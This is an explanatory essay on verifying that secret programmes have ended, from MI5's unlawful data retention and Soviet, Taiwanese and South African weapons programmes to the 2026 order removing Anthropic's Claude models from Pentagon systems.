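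The commissioner's power to refuse warrants gave MI5 a reason both to keep the problem from him and to report it, because an adviser had warned the board in December 2018 that discovery would damage trust and lead to calls to curb MI5's powers. MI5 decided to tell him in late January 2019. A week later, its deputy head sent him a letter saying that adapting to the new surveillance law had "gone well so far".

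Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) argues that MI5 "at its highest levels" disregarded the law. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal criticised MI5's management board but had no evidence that officers had tried to hide information. It called the failure to inform the commissioner a serious misjudgement. It also found that the Home Office approved bulk warrants from 2016 to April 2019 without making adequate enquiries (Euronews, 2023).

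Liberty and Privacy International asked the tribunal to quash the unlawful warrants and order MI5 to destroy the data it had obtained under them. The tribunal refused both requests, although it rejected the government's argument that the law required it to refuse. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it for too long, and that nobody had shown harm to any individual. It also reasoned that searching through years of warrants to identify the unlawful ones would be extremely difficult, and that quashing them or destroying the data would badly damage national security.

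The judges' concern about destroying everything is understandable, because the groups' request covered much more than the data MI5 had kept too long. But the judges also said that destroying only the unlawfully retained data would be very damaging. That may be right if this small proportion of the data included valuable intelligence. Outsiders cannot assess the claim, because the tribunal gave its detailed reasons in a closed judgment.

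The tribunal also thought the commissioner had already provided an effective remedy. In April 2019 Sir Adrian Fulford, the then commissioner, had warned MI5 that his colleagues would probably refuse future warrants unless it could show it would handle new data lawfully. His inspectors visited repeatedly and told MI5 to start deleting the data it held in breach of the rules. By October he was confident that MI5's new arrangements met the required standard, though it still had much of the data to delete. MI5 needed new warrants to do its work, so the threat of refusing them was more useful than cancelling old ones.

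The Dutch CTIVD had reached a different result in June 2022, when its complaints department ordered the country's intelligence agencies to destroy five bulk datasets. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had complained that the agencies were keeping bulk data beyond the legal limit by declaring entire datasets relevant, and the department agreed. The order was easier to carry out than the one sought against MI5 because it named particular datasets. Parliament later used the temporary law to let the agencies keep such datasets for longer with a minister's permission.

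### Why weapons programmes escape these bodies

Most of these courts and commissioners deal only with surveillance. The American surveillance court cannot order the Pentagon to end a secret weapons project, and a British judicial commissioner does not approve research at a weapons laboratory. Surveillance affects identifiable people's privacy, so judges can ask whether a particular intrusion is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A secret missile project may affect nobody's legal rights during development, and decisions about its cost or usefulness are matters of policy.

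A funding bar or a treaty ban would give judges a clearer rule to apply to a weapons programme, but somebody would still need to know about the breach and have the right to sue. Companies can sometimes challenge a stop order against themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did so in 2026 after the government ordered its removal from Pentagon systems. Nobody has the same commercial reason to sue when a programme keeps running despite a stop order.

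Ordinary courts have occasionally heard claims about secret military sites. In 1994 former workers and the widows of two others sued over the Air Force base at Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51. They alleged that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits and made workers ill. The suit led the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect the site, but in 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted the base from waste-law requirements to disclose classified information. The courts then dismissed the workers' claims because the evidence was a state secret.

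## Checks from outside the state

A government that runs a forbidden weapons programme is unlikely to give its judges the evidence they would need to stop it. Other states can put pressure on it by holding it to a treaty or by threatening to withdraw trade or military protection. But a foreign leader who says a programme has ended may be lying, or may believe it because his generals have lied to him. Pressure can work on a leader who is lying, since he is able to order the programme stopped. If his subordinates are deceiving him, pressure may only lead him to issue another order that they ignore.

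### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the depositaries, or official custodians, of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

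After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine producer, to work alongside the Ministry of Defence's existing laboratories. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no treaty body had the right to inspect the site.

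Foreign intelligence agencies knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Gregory Koblentz, 2004) quotes a 1970 American government review that called useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling "nonexistent". That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His information led British and American intelligence to double their estimates of the number of Soviet biological warfare sites. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a more senior official's account of the programme.

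Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that toured former American weapons sites, and what he saw convinced him that the American programme had ended. He resigned soon afterwards. An inspection can therefore reassure the visitors about their rival as well as expose cheating by the host, but this one came nearly 20 years after the treaty.

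### A decree with a loophole

Koblentz argues that secrecy especially weakens civilian control of biological weapons programmes. Governments keep these weapons more secret than most others because the public finds them repulsive, they work best as a surprise and the 1972 treaty made discovery more politically damaging. The Soviet Union classified its programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. Few officials outside such a programme know enough to question its managers, who can conceal embarrassing facts and obstruct policies they dislike. As an American example, he cites the CIA, which kept toxins after Nixon's order.

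If he is right, a treaty ban without inspections leaves a government that cheats less able to stop the work later, because it has to hide the work more carefully than before.

In May 1990, under American and British pressure, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, issued a secret decree ending Biopreparat's research, development and testing of weapons. Koblentz describes how General Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, and his military allies preserved most of the programme. Kalinin inserted a clause that allowed funding to continue for all of Biopreparat's activities. He then kept the decree from the directors of its institutes so that they could act on it only on orders from headquarters, and headquarters gave none. The decree's main effect was that Biopreparat hid its work better from the civilians in the Kremlin.

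This account relies heavily on Alibek, who had reasons to emphasise the part played by Kalinin, his superior. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, also thought that the leaders probably did not know everything and had no reliable way to check what the military and the KGB told them.

But a senior colleague sent Gorbachev a written account of the programme in the month of the decree. The account is among papers that a Kremlin official kept and the journalist David Hoffman later published. The Soviet government kept telling Britain and the United States that it had no offensive programme. Gorbachev probably knew that these denials were false, but not whether his order had worked. Both explanations that a foreign government has to consider, that the leader is lying and that he doesn't know what his military is doing, were therefore partly true.

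Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, went further in public. In April 1992 he signed a decree banning biological work that breached the convention, and the next month he acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Koblentz reports that Yeltsin had similar trouble dismantling the programme. One likely reason is that he left people who had run it in charge of what remained, including Kalinin, who remained head of Biopreparat.

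### Visits to some of the laboratories

In a joint statement with the US and UK, issued in Moscow in September 1992, Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. It said it had also cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and their research budget by 30 per cent. Those percentages are weak evidence of a stop, because the statement gave no starting figures and the remaining staff could have been doing defensive research, which the treaty permits, or continuing their earlier work.

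The access Russia offered was more useful. American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). An American official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists said they could enter the whole site, take samples, interview the staff and record the visit. The three governments left military sites to working groups, which would consider reciprocal visits with protection for confidential information.

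It is hard to establish how many visits followed, because two British ministers gave Parliament different accounts, both recorded in Hansard, the official record of debates. In April 1994 one minister said that experts had visited five non-military sites, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). Five years later another minister counted four sites and dated the visits to October 1993 and January 1994. The second minister may have left out the November 1992 visit, which would explain the lower count but not the change from September to October.

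The public could not learn what the experts had found either. In April 1994, when an MP asked about the state of Russia's programme, a defence minister replied that the agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence, according to Hansard. Confidentiality made it easier for Russia to open its laboratories, but it also meant only a few officials could judge whether Russia was complying.

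The visits ended because the three governments could not agree on what reciprocity required. Russian teams made return visits in early 1994 to American and British sites, including premises of the drug company Pfizer. Russia wanted all three countries to be treated equally in any inspection of military laboratories and any account of past programmes. The American and British governments regarded their own programmes as long finished and Russia's as the one in question. The talks on rules for military visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. The Defence Ministry's main biological sites, at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), never opened to Western inspectors.

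Negotiators spent most of the following years drafting an inspection system for the whole convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss a country determined to cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection is partly right, because the fermenters that grow vaccines can also grow weapons. But routine visits would at least have made cheating slower and more expensive, and would have given insiders like Pasechnik someone to talk to.

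In its annual compliance report of April 2025, the US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records that Russia denies having a stockpile or doing any illegal development or production. In May 2026, Russia's representative in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*.

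Outsiders can do little to test the American assessment because most of the intelligence behind it is secret. Satellite photographs published in 2024 showed large new buildings at Sergiev Posad, some with features typical of high-security laboratories, but a laboratory for defensive work would look the same from above. Russia has never fully documented what it did with the Soviet programme, which is a good reason for suspicion but does not prove that it kept any part of it.

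### Taiwan's promises

The United States had far more influence over Taiwan, which depended on American protection against China. After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, Taiwan's military planned its own nuclear weapons programme. By 1973 Taiwan had a 40-megawatt Canadian research reactor, the same model India used to make plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974, according to FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*. To make a bomb, Taiwan would also have needed a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium chemically from used reactor fuel.

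*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects declassified American documents on Taiwan's nuclear programme. In September 1976, after reports that Taiwan was trying to buy reprocessing technology, the American ambassador obtained a written promise that Taiwan would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo confirmed this in person. Within four months, the State Department learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about the same technology.

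In early 1977 an American team visited the institute. Around the same time, someone, probably an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear material, found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that no safeguards covered. Used fuel could have left that way without appearing in the accounts, although nobody found that any had. The United States then stopped asking Taiwan for promises about its intentions and demanded that it suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end all work leading to weapons material and put every present and future nuclear facility under safeguards.

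Chiang accepted in April. The institute shut down the reactor and closed its "hot laboratory", where staff could handle highly radioactive material and might have separated small amounts of plutonium. Most of the staff were told the shutdown was routine maintenance, and only a few officials knew otherwise. The reactor restarted in 1978, on American conditions. That summer another team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military institute, and Chiang, by then president, had to give a further assurance. He complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

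American officials never settled whether Chiang was deceiving them or his scientists were deceiving him. The general who ran the military institute did not want the inspectors there and did not support his government's public statements against nuclear weapons. There may also have been no deception. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the aim as being able to build a bomb within a few months, without having decided to build one. A leader with that policy could honestly deny any intention of making nuclear weapons while his scientists prepared everything needed to make them.

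An American visit in May 1979 found nothing suspicious, but work towards plutonium separation resumed in the 1980s. The United States learned of it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, who became a CIA informant in 1984. Chang met his case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions about projects. He also photographed documents. Eric Cheung interviewed him for CNN in 2025 (*How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*).

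In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. President Chiang died the same month, and American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the work. They visited the institute and found a facility for handling radioactive fuel that broke Taiwan's earlier commitments, though it had not yet separated any plutonium. Lee signed another pledge, but this time American specialists also dismantled the separation plant and oversaw the removal of irradiated fuel and heavy water. Removing the heavy water mattered more than the pledge, because the reactor could not run without it and shut down permanently.

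In 1977 Taiwan kept the reactor and its trained staff, so the suspension was easy to reverse. To restart the programme after 1988, Taiwan would have had to obtain new heavy water and rebuild a plant that American intelligence was looking for. David Albright, a specialist on the programme, told Cheung that Chang had given the United States evidence that Taiwan could not deny. Earlier confrontations had started from suspicions, which Taiwan could answer with a cover story about civilian research.

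This kind of enforcement depends on unequal power. Burr points out that the United States could not change the course of India's or Pakistan's nuclear programmes in the same way. Such enforcement also serves the interests of the country applying the pressure. Some Taiwanese regard Chang as a traitor who deprived the island of a deterrent, while Albright thinks a Taiwanese bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely.

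### Counting South Africa's uranium

South Africa ended its nuclear weapons programme before foreign inspectors knew for certain that it had one. President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon decided to dismantle the country's six bombs and the parts of a seventh. Between mid-1990 and September 1991, technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's atomic energy corporation. Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor, audited the work and reported directly to de Klerk.

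South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in July 1991, when it had almost finished dismantling its bombs. It had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, but not what it had used the material for. IAEA inspectors began checking the declaration that November. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, so for 16 months the inspectors were counting uranium from the bombs without official confirmation that the bombs had existed.

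The basic method was material accounting, which compares how much material a plant should have left with how much it has in storage, as investigators did with the CIA's shellfish toxin. This works only if the production figure is right, and a state that wanted to hide a bomb could declare that it had produced less.

An enrichment plant's production can be checked because the plant only separates uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, from the rest of the uranium. It doesn't create any, so all the uranium-235 that enters the plant must end up in the enriched product, the depleted waste or the equipment.

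Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kg of uranium-235, and the state declared a product containing 270 kg of it. The waste should then contain the other 440 kg, or about 0.44 per cent of its weight. If samples show only 0.42 per cent, about 21 kg is unaccounted for, which is close to the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. The method requires very precise measurements, because an error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the waste would produce the same gap.

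The South African figures did not balance at first. Inspectors had to work through years of the plant's daily operating records, with help from people who had run it, before they concluded that its possible output was consistent with the declared amount. After de Klerk's announcement they also examined the records of the bombs' dismantling, visited the former weapons sites and watched workers make two underground test shafts unusable. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that any part of the programme was continuing.

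"Consistent" allows for a margin of error, and the inspectors could not prove that no uranium was missing. The government had also destroyed the bomb designs before the inspectors could see them. Destroying them was sensible, because anyone with a copy could have used it, but it left fewer ways to check the programme's history. Mouton's audit and the records officials chose to keep of uranium going into and out of the weapons partly made up for this.

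### Project Coast

De Klerk's government was ending another secret weapons programme at the same time, with much worse results. Project Coast began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. It used front companies to develop chemical and biological agents, including poisons for assassinations. South Africa had been a member of the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect.

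The military committee that supervised Coast knew little about what it was funding. Koblentz quotes the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid and found that the committee had been "grossly negligent". The programme's managers also misled de Klerk, and later President Nelson Mandela, about its offensive purpose. De Klerk had known about the nuclear bombs since he was minister responsible for energy, so he was better placed to supervise their destruction than the destruction of Coast's weapons.

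The government closed Coast in 1993. Its managers had orders to transfer the technical records to computer discs for storage in a safe and to destroy the paper copies. They reported dumping stocks of chemicals at sea, but no international inspectors had counted the stocks beforehand. American and British diplomats raised concerns with de Klerk in April 1994 and later with Mandela's government. Mandela's government took Basson back into the army's medical service, partly to keep him under its control.

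In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and then found trunks of Coast documents that he had kept. Officials had reported four years earlier that they had carried out the order to destroy these papers. An ordinary drugs investigation thus revealed that the order had failed and that the programme's closure was incomplete. Basson denied wrongdoing, and in 2002 a court acquitted him of all the charges against him, which included murder, fraud and drug dealing.

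Bacteria had survived as well. In 2002 Daan Goosen, a former head of Coast's biological laboratory, had a sample of genetically altered bacteria carried to the United States in a toothpaste tube, hoping to sell the US government a larger collection. An inventory of the laboratory's cultures could not have shown whether he had the only ones, because a few cells can grow into any quantity.

### What an outsider can check

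The four programmes left outside checkers with very different evidence.

| Programme | Countable material | Records | Access to sites | Insiders | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet and Russian biological weapons | None, since cultures regrow | Incomplete official declaration | Some civilian sites, no military ones | Pasechnik and Alibek | What the military laboratories kept or continued |
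| Taiwanese nuclear weapons | Reactor fuel, plutonium and heavy water | Cover stories about civilian research | Repeated American visits | Chang | Who authorised the work in the 1980s |
| South African nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium | Operating and dismantling records, but no bomb designs | Wide access for the IAEA | Former staff, with government approval | A margin of error in the uranium account |
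| Project Coast | Some chemicals, no reliable count of cultures | Supposedly destroyed, partly found in 1997 | No routine international inspection | Scientists who later testified | Whether other copies and cultures survive |

Countable material made the most difference in South Africa, because the IAEA could check the government's account against physical quantities. Enriched uranium is expensive to make and does not multiply. Counting works less well for germs, which reproduce, and for computer files, which can be copied, so many proposals to verify AI agreements concentrate on counting chips.

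Site access helps most when visitors know where to look. Pasechnik told the British which institutes to ask about, and the Americans returned to a compound they had already inspected several times because of what Chang told them. But insiders can be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence believed that Saddam Hussein had a larger biological weapons programme than in 1991, partly because of false stories from Iraqi defectors. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could have checked those claims, but the invasion began before they had finished.

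The South African case was also easier because the government wanted foreigners to believe it. Joining the nuclear treaty would help end the country's isolation, so officials had a reason to keep the plant's logs and help inspectors interpret them. If they had shredded the logs along with the bomb designs, the IAEA could still have weighed the uranium, but it would have had much less evidence of how much there should have been.

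## The 2026 order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered all its agencies, including the Pentagon, to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Court papers, leaked memos and interviews make this an unusually well-documented stop order on AI in classified networks, but they do not establish when the last use ended. Checking that people have stopped using an AI model is harder than checking South Africa's uranium, which inspectors could weigh.

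### Two posts on social media

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, because it thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible and that Claude was too unreliable to wage lethal warfare on its own. The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

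Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces the two orders that followed. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for no more than six months.

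The orders applied to one supplier and did not stop the work its models were used for. Analysts would go on searching intelligence reports and satellite images with other companies' models.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. According to Lin's order, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Many of these agencies seem to have used Claude as a general office tool, which an administrator can switch off centrally. The Pentagon had more to undo. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) described the technology as already embedded in military platforms.

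The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Mint, reported that US Central Command used Claude in the attack, hours after the orders, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. This use was permitted because Trump had given the Pentagon six months to remove Claude.

### A deadline that kept moving

The six-month deadline, counted from Trump's post, would have been 27 August. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo that press reports date to 6 March and the court dates to 5 March. She gave the department 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September.

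CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* says the memo covered key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reports that officials were to remove Anthropic's products first from systems supporting critical missions. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the main deadline that they had stopped using the products on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption.

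She issued a second memo on 2 April. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. The 180 days started again, so the new deadline was 29 September.

The Pentagon did not publicly explain the change, but the date suggests that it was responding to a court ruling. On 26 March Judge Lin had temporarily barred the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one version of the supply chain designation. She delayed the ban for seven days to allow an emergency appeal, as Chambers records, so it took effect on 2 April. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The Pentagon was probably trying to use that freedom when it ordered the removal in a memo that did not mention the designation.

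The order was then passed down slowly. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice on 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some had apparently received an earlier warning. To leave time for paperwork, the laboratory told contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

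Anyone in the Air Force could read Hegseth's post on the day he wrote it, so the order was not secret from the people who had to carry it out. Helms's oral order in 1970, by contrast, passed through a few men who could barely discuss it. But Hegseth's post did not include the contract wording, reporting form or definition of an Anthropic product that contracting officers needed, and those still had to come down through the hierarchy.

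### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. One law was a procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, whose use Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court was reluctant to impose "judicial management" on how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The ban on contractors' use of Claude in defence work therefore stayed in force under the second law, although Lin had blocked it under the first.

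In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misapplied a law aimed at saboteurs to a company that had shown no sign of sabotage. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, record that she cancelled the designation under the 2010 law. According to MeriTalk, she again left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

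By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply altered versions, and did not require proof of malice. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because negotiations failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public.

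The two courts also drew different conclusions from the government's continued dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". She thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded by the argument that the government had kept using Claude. Its view is easier to accept for use during the phase-out than for the contract talks, because a department that fears a supplier may still need a few months to replace it.

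Officials were divided too. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day Michael insisted the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

Neither ruling required the Pentagon to use Claude, so the removal could continue whichever side won. The rulings matter more to contractors, because the D.C. Circuit's decision may require them to find and report Anthropic products in their government work, and to stop using them if told to.

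On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

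### Why removal took months

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence and targeting data, relied on Claude. The American software company Palantir built Maven. People familiar with the system told the BBC that analysts use it to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, and that they passed this material to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Some American allies also share intelligence through it, according to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished.

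Engineers who replace Claude with another model have to repeat their tests and may have to rewrite the instructions they give it. They usually adjust instructions until a particular model's answers are good enough, and a different model may handle the same instructions badly. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, and a rival's model presumably needed similar checks. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

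The Pentagon also had no replacement ready in March. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News. To remove Claude without leaving a gap, the Pentagon first had to bring in OpenAI and other suppliers and make their models work on those networks. Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

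The war made any gap in AI support more harmful. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and could be ready for the next strike in under four hours. He was describing AI-assisted work in general, and CBS's source said Claude was mainly used to sift intelligence reports. Still, a commander who removed Claude in March would have had to slow down or rely on a substitute that his staff had not tested in combat. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to tools from OpenAI and other companies.

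Many contractors did not know where Claude was in their supply chains. A company may buy software from a second firm that sends some of its work to Claude through a third. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that it is very hard for most vendors to certify that they have removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, since their software might contain open-source code that Anthropic wrote. Trade associations complained to Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that Claude had helped to make. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics system in 2025, removing Claude from her computer leaves that code in place.

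By early April the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic but had only begun to remove Claude, according to the D.C. Circuit's account in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic supplied the government with a special version called Claude Gov. Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a customer almost immediately, but only the Pentagon and its contractors could stop this one, so the people who depended on the model also had to carry out the order to remove it.

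### The NSA and Mythos

While other parts of the Pentagon were removing Claude, the NSA reportedly started using a new Anthropic model. On 7 April Anthropic announced it would provide Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, for defensive cybersecurity work. Later that month Axios reported that the NSA was using a preview version despite the designation. One of Axios's sources said use was spreading within the department (TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban*). Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon commented.

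The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Davies had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems. It is hard to read a phase-out for tools already in use as covering a model that Anthropic announced five days after the second memo.

The NSA may have had separate permission. In a May interview with CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the government as a whole was handling it. On 17 April, senior White House officials had talked with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about working together on Mythos. But no public document shows that anyone exempted the NSA from the memo, or whether anyone consulted Davies.

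In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The word "parts" suggests that others kept it. The White House was evidently now involved in deciding who could use the model, although under the memo the chief information officer decided on exceptions.

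### What is known about exemptions

On paper, Davies would consider an exemption only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. These terms presumably carried over to the April memo, which was almost identical to the first.

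The "no viable alternative" test would have been easy to meet at first, because Anthropic was the only supplier on classified networks and nearly every important classified use of Claude lacked an alternative. The test became harder to meet as other models arrived on those networks, so an honest reviewer in September should have refused requests that would have passed in March.

Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". No known public report gives the number of units that applied or records Davies granting or refusing any exemption. She might have granted none, because extending the deadline to 29 September gave everyone more time without an exemption. Or she might have granted several and kept them classified, because a list of exemptions would show which operations depended on Claude.

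### Was Claude in use after the deadline?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the percentage referred to systems, users, queries or something else. The amount of work left could vary greatly depending on the measure, and the hardest systems to move often come last.

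On Monday 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department repeated the statement to MeriTalk. The BBC had asked because several people had told it that Claude was still widely used. They said as recently as the previous week the department had used Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran.

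These accounts conflict most directly over Maven, since the BBC's sources said Claude was in the system and Michael said it was no longer there. Both could be partly right if Palantir had made another model the default but some users could still select Claude. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing what they had seen earlier in the year. Michael had a reason to present the move as nearly finished because he had led the failed negotiations.

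The timing does not settle the matter, because the deadline of Tuesday 29 September fell within "last week", which ran from Monday 28 September to Sunday 4 October. An analyst who used Claude on Monday was within the phase-out but would have needed an exemption to use it on Thursday.

| Reported use | Was it permitted? |
|---|---|
| Iran strikes, from 28 February | Yes, under the six-month phase-out |
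| NSA's use of Mythos, from April | Unclear, since the model was new and no exemption is public |
| Classified work between 27 August and 29 September | Probably, under the April memo, though later than Trump and Hegseth had announced |
| Operations and analysis in the week of 28 September | Yes until Tuesday, and afterwards only under an exemption |
| Any use after 5 October | Only under an exemption, and contrary to the Pentagon's statement |

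Whether the work was allowed in September depends on which order applied. Lin's March injunction took effect on 2 April and barred the government from carrying out the February orders, so their August deadline probably no longer applied. Without the injunction, the same work in September would have needed the president's permission or an exemption from Davies.

On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow. This reply is narrower than the statement of 5 October. It is consistent with no use at all, but also with an arrangement under which the NSA still used Mythos to find software flaws.

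Some use may also have gone uncounted, because an inventory of licensed software would not list a personal account. In October *WIRED* reported that a contractor working for Accenture, a consulting firm, had connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified Pentagon network used by several intelligence agencies, where it operated for about two months. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), which relays the report, does not date the two months, so they may have ended before the deadline.

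An inspector general could probably settle most of these questions. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that recorded a risk score for users' prompts, which Anthropic could not see. If the Pentagon kept those records with their dates, the inspector general could look for any made after 29 September and compare them with Davies's exemptions. The inspector general would also need to ask the department, Palantir and the cloud companies whether they had deleted their copies of the models, because the statement of 5 October covered only the models' use.

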